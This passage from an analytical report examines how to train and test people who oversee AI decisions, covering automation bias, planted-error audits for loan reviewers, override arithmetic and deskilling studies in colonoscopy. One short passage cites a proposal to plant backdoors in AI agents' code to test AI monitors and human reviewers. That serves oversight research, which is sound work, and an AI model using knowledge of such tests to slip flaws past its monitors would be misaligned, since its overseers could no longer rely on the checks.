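Another approach is to let trainees experience failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered rare failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was small and mainly measured checking, so it is weaker evidence that such training prevents wrong decisions.

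Seeing modern AI fail has sometimes made people suspicious of it in general. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment on whether "debugging" an AI system, by critically examining its performance, would improve people's use of its advice. The 234 participants relied on the system less afterwards, but not more appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise describes studies in which clinicians' trust dropped sharply after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing within its expected limits.

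In an experiment on screen design, one group caught more AI errors than another because it was more suspicious of the AI's advice, without being any better at recognising errors. The AI in the experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), was right in 75 percent of trials. With one interface, people overrode 43.8 percent of its wrong advice and 32.2 percent of its correct advice. With another, they overrode 35.4 and 22.6 percent. In 100 trials, the first group would catch 11 of the 25 errors and reject 24 correct answers, while the second would catch nine errors and reject 17 correct answers. Training that only shows people failures could also make them more suspicious without making them better at recognising errors.

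Feedback lets people learn both from accepting wrong advice and from rejecting correct advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67 percent of the time and a model with a bad record 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed a consistently wrong model 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent.

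People did not learn which adviser to trust from five conversations without feedback. With feedback, they learned to distrust a bad adviser, but Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that true arguments persuaded people more often than false ones. Overseers usually work with a system that is right most of the time, so they need feedback that helps them spot its errors.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students seemed to notice that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Because all of them attended the lecture, the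 study can't show what effect the lecture had. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice on cases and teacher-led discussion.

On this evidence, the most promising training for the loan reviewer would first teach the system's known faults, then provide practice on a mix of right and wrong recommendations, showing the correct answer after each one. Support for this combination is still inferred from separate experiments, most of them on people who were not overseers.

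### Discriminatory recommendations

Feedback is harder to give when the error is discrimination, which may be visible only across many decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct for it. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one the researchers programmed to be fair.

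The professionals followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias. The European Commission adds in its summary of the study that participants' own biases still affected their choices.

EU Policy Lab (2024), an account by the Commission's own researchers, reports that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so automation bias alone does not explain the result. A course that only taught them to trust the AI less would have addressed the wrong problem, since they could reject a fair recommendation and discriminate themselves. The experiment suggests that professional experience in hiring or lending is not enough, but it did not test any training, so it does not show whether practice with unfair patterns would have helped.

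A hiring experiment at the University of Washington suggests that awareness of their own biases may help people resist an AI's bias. Participants chose three of five candidates with advice from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13 percent when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. The gain is modest, and awareness of one's own prejudice does not reveal which candidates the AI has ranked unfairly.

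### From short experiments to daily work

Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in a system an organisation would want to use. ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in half of Puppart and Aru's puzzles, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases for one group. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day with a system that is right 99 percent of the time would see about one error every two days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trainees who stay alert for an hour when errors are frequent may therefore not stay alert over a month when errors are rare.

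Laboratory conditions can also make people look worse at catching AI errors than they are. Participants usually can't ask a colleague or call the applicant, and their mistakes don't harm real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The doctors in Pakistan could consult other resources but had only about 12 minutes per case. In a hospital, they might have had less time or more help.

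Evidence from ordinary care suggests that people miss AI errors outside the laboratory too, though perhaps less often than the most dramatic experiments imply. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases and corrected it in the rest. Ten percent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The study did not compare clinicians by training, so it can't show whether training helped them catch the errors.

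## Whether competence can be tested and how long it lasts

A rule that requires competent overseers is hard to enforce unless an inspector can tell who is competent. Training records are not enough to establish this, because the effects of training vary so much. Test results also go out of date because suppliers change their systems and people may lose skills they stop using.

### Checklists and trials

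In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing under the EU AI Act to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment.

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles audits that companies already know. But the checklist only shows that these measures are in place, and an overseer can pass and still miss most of the system's errors. An auditor could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length.

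In a trial, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers count how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This measures what Article 14 of the Act is supposed to achieve. But it requires people who can design and interpret experiments, and the result may not hold elsewhere, since a trial with radiologists provides little evidence of how well recruiters would oversee a system. Even in one hospital, a new version of the system or a change of staff may require another trial, and Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat it.

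They suggest combining the two methods by running a trial only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but an arrangement that does not work can still clearly pass the checklist, and then nobody would run a trial. A regulator could guard against this by choosing some organisations for trials at random, or by requiring trials wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

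Langer and colleagues warn that without a measurable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it was the best possible one. Small firms without a compliance department may instead avoid AI because they can't tell whether they are within the law.

### Planting known errors among real cases

An organisation can run a cheaper trial by hiding known errors in everyday work, as airports already do. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, describes software that projects fictional threats onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies similarly plant flaws, such as a backdoor in computer code, among the work of their AI agents. It cites the precedent of American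 laboratories, which must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions.

A bank could test its loan reviewers like this:

1. It takes closed applications for which two experienced colleagues have confirmed the right decision and the AI recommended it.
2. In some of them, it changes the AI's recommendation to include an error the system is known to make, such as counting another person's debt.
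3. It puts the altered and unaltered files into the reviewers' normal queue under invented names, and makes sure that none of them leads to a real decision.
4. It calculates the detection rate from the altered files and the false override rate from the unaltered ones.

If the planted errors are cruder than the system's real mistakes, even poor overseers will look competent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of planted items that represent what screeners have to find, and allowing for how hard each image is. Research offers limited help with making planted errors realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and so does not reflect what overseers do all day.

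A second problem is that many decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, offers a partial solution. The tester first establishes a correct answer independently, keeps it as a reference and then introduces a single known error. To test a recruiter, the tester could take a CV that the AI tool had summarised correctly and delete five years of experience from the summary. The recruiter would then have a definite error to find, even if people disagreed about whether the applicant deserved the job.

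This works for factual errors, but an overseer who catches every altered CV may still miss a pattern of discrimination. To test for that, a tester would have to plant such a pattern, for example by lowering the scores of all applicants from one region in a batch of 200, and see whether the overseer reports it.

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. On an announced test day, a reviewer may open every document, so the test shows their ability rather than their usual practice. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which organisations supply deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. A bank could tell its reviewers that it plants errors throughout the year without saying when. It could also compare results from announced and unannounced tests. A large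 gap would suggest that the problem is attention or workload rather than knowledge.

A test of the whole oversight arrangement can hide weak human reviewers. The measure in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, which is the right figure for judging the arrangement as a whole. But if the monitors catch 90 of 100 flaws and the reviewers catch 2 of the other 10, only 8 percent get through, even though the reviewers missed 80 percent of the flaws left to them.

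### One overseer and 500 cases

Suppose the bank's system handles 500 loan applications and gets 2 percent of them wrong. The reviewer catches 7 of the 10 errors but also overrides 5 percent of the 490 correct outputs.

| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 10 | 3 |
| Correct outputs turned into errors | 0 | 24.5 on average |
| Wrong decisions in total | 10 | 27.5 on average |

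About 27 or 28 decisions end up wrong, nearly three times as many as if the bank had let the system decide alone.

As in the Nevada example, review helps only if it removes more errors (*e* × *d* per case) than it adds ((1 − *e*) × *f*). The two are equal when

*f* = *d* × *e* / (1 − *e*) = 0.7 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.014

The reviewer therefore helps only if they wrongly override fewer than about 1.4 percent of correct outputs, or 7 out of 490.

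The calculation makes the same assumptions as the Nevada example, that the reviewer corrects every error they catch and that all errors are equally bad. It also assumes that the reviewer performs as well in daily work as in the test, and that each wrong override takes effect without a second check. If overrides went to a colleague who always decided correctly, the 24 or 25 mistaken ones would take time but do no harm to applicants. If letting an AI error through did five times as much harm as wrongly overriding a correct output, the break-even rate would rise to about 7 percent and this reviewer would be worth having. The reviewer would break even if it did 3.5 times as much harm.

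A pass mark must therefore reflect how often the system is wrong in use. If the system were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the break-even false override rate would be 7.8 percent, and a reviewer with the same two rates would be useful.

A competence test must measure how often a reviewer wrongly rejects correct outputs as well as how often they catch faulty ones, because a reviewer judged only on detection could score 100 percent by rejecting everything. For uses such as certifying X-ray screeners, Hofer recommends measures that combine hits with false alarms rather than the hit rate alone.

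### How many errors a test needs

Ten errors are too few to establish a reviewer's detection rate. Someone who catches 70 percent in the long run will sometimes catch 5 out of 10 and sometimes 9. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40 to 89 percent, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between about 60 and 78 percent.

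The number of errors in a test matters when a job depends on the result. If the pass mark is 80 percent, a reviewer whose true detection rate is 70 percent has a 38 percent chance of passing by luck when the test contains 10 errors, but only about a 2 percent chance when it contains 100.

The false override rate is easier to measure, because the same test contains 490 correct outputs. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 5 percent of them, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.3 percent. Even a reviewer who caught every error would need a false override rate below about 2 percent to do more good than harm with this system. So on the assumptions above, 500 cases are enough to show that this reviewer makes decisions worse, but not how well they catch errors.

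At the natural error rate of 2 percent, the bank would need 5,000 cases to get 100 errors, which is more than 400 hours of work at five minutes per case. Planting 100 errors among 500 cases would cut this to about 42 hours, but then one case in five would be wrong, which could keep reviewers unusually alert. Planting two errors a week would be more realistic and would give about 100 in a year.

Airports faced the same difficulty. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends combining data until the sample is large enough to judge an individual. The thesis on baggage inspection describes the reliability and validity of such scores as poorly researched, but in data on 728 screeners at a European airport, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, provided the images were hard enough. The scores also predicted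 how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Loan files take longer to read than X-ray images, so a bank would collect such data far more slowly.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

Even an accurate score describes an overseer only at the time of the test. Overseers may later lose their skill because an AI system has taken over the practice that maintained it, which is called **deskilling**. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

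Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used the tool for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

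Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so these figures are not detection rates in the sense used for overseers.

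Other explanations are therefore possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The results with AI fit this explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

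Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If they hurried in the second period, they could have found less without losing any skill. The centres' overall detection rate without AI, 25.7 percent, was also well below the American target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more.

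Another criticism seems weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's other measures, which did not fall by a statistically significant amount. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is similar to the fall in the main result. The study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, which is better evidence against a serious loss.

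The doctors may also have changed what they paid attention to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest in a letter on the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that people who can rely on a tool for one part of a task shift their effort to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

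### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

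| Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | When the later measurement took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI for other patients |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 27.2% | After AI was removed |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 36.3% | After AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Three of the experienced doctors found more than before and three found less. But the confidence interval for the experienced group does not rule out a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one.

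Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. In their account, it may appear while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and fade after the tool is removed. If so, the effect would matter most for overseers, because they keep working with the system.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

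Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI tool later did better on quality measures when working independently than doctors trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the tool from differences in talent.

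*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Deskilling in colonoscopy is reasonable to suspect but not yet established.

### Coding, accounting and puzzles

Evidence from other work is more consistent, but most of it comes from short experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI got better results while they had it, but once they had to work without it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. An overseer who gives up might approve a file because a discrepancy in it is tedious to trace.

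Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the task, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill overseers need. The experiment shows that people learned less with the assistant, but not that they lost a skill they already had.

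A 2018 study of accountants is a better example of skill loss. The accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study, told Scientific American that when the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

How people use AI may affect their skills more than how often they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. But their later skill depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

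An article published by the World Economic Forum in July 2026, which gives its author's own views, argues that people who oversee AI gradually lose the skill they need to do it. People learn to judge work by doing it, but once AI does the work, they only review it. For example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may eventually lose the ability to spot a strategic omission. The article concludes that a better AI system can weaken oversight, because it leaves people with less practice.

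The argument is plausible, and Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma. But the article offers no measurements of overseers to support its claim that in many cases they could no longer do the job without AI. It does cite a science test on which experts score about 65 percent and the leading AI model about 94 percent, but this shows that AI has improved, not that the experts have got worse.

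The argument also rests on the assumption that doing a task and checking it are one skill, but people can get worse at one without getting worse at the other. After two years of reviewing, a lawyer may draft more slowly but still notice a missing clause, especially if they get regular feedback on what they missed. The colonoscopy, coding and puzzle studies all measured how people worked or what they knew without AI. None measured whether overseers catch fewer of an AI system's errors after a year or two of reviewing. Planting errors in the work they review throughout the year would show whether they do.

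### What a rule would have to require

A rule meant to keep overseers competent would need to require a new test after a significant system update. An update can introduce new faults, but it can also improve the system enough that a previously helpful overseer does more harm than good. If the error rate in the loan example falls from 2 to 1 percent, the break-even false override rate falls from 1.4 to 0.7 percent. A reviewer who performs the same as before, with a false override rate of 1 percent, would then go from helping to doing harm.

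Each new test also needs new planted errors, because the old ones represent the old system's faults. Frequent updates therefore make testing harder, as well as training. If a bank planted two errors a week for each reviewer and its supplier updated the system every month, it would collect only eight or nine results per reviewer for each version, too few to judge each reviewer on that version alone. The bank could combine the results of ten reviewers to check whether the team still catches errors, and judge individuals on faults that the update did not affect.

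The right retesting interval is harder to set when the system stays the same. Licensed occupations often retest at least once a year, but the evidence on AI does not support any particular interval. The Polish decline, if it was real, appeared within about three months, while the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline over a longer period. A regulator could start with a yearly test and shorten the interval if overseers' results fall from one test to the next.

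The rule would also need to include regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the system switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate checks of performance with and without it. Switching it off for real patients could mean missed polyps, since the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9 percent before they had it. A bank can avoid this kind of risk by using closed files for practice. The puzzle experiment also supports having reviewers decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

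Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". So any fixed number of hours would be a guess, and the rule should also require organisations to check whether the practice works.

Finally, organisations would have to keep records of results as well as attendance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a suitable model, in which AI companies record whether and how a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, whether AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. ICO guidance likewise advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including their challenges to the system and what they considered. For the bank's overseers, the record would also need to include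 the version of the system, how many planted errors each person was shown, how many they caught, and how many correct outputs they rejected.

An attendance list might show that a reviewer completed a two-hour course in March, while a record of results might show that the reviewer caught 70 of 100 planted errors and overrode 12 of 900 correct outputs. If the system is wrong 2 percent of the time, that reviewer would remove 7 of the 10 errors in every 500 cases and add 6 or 7 new ones.
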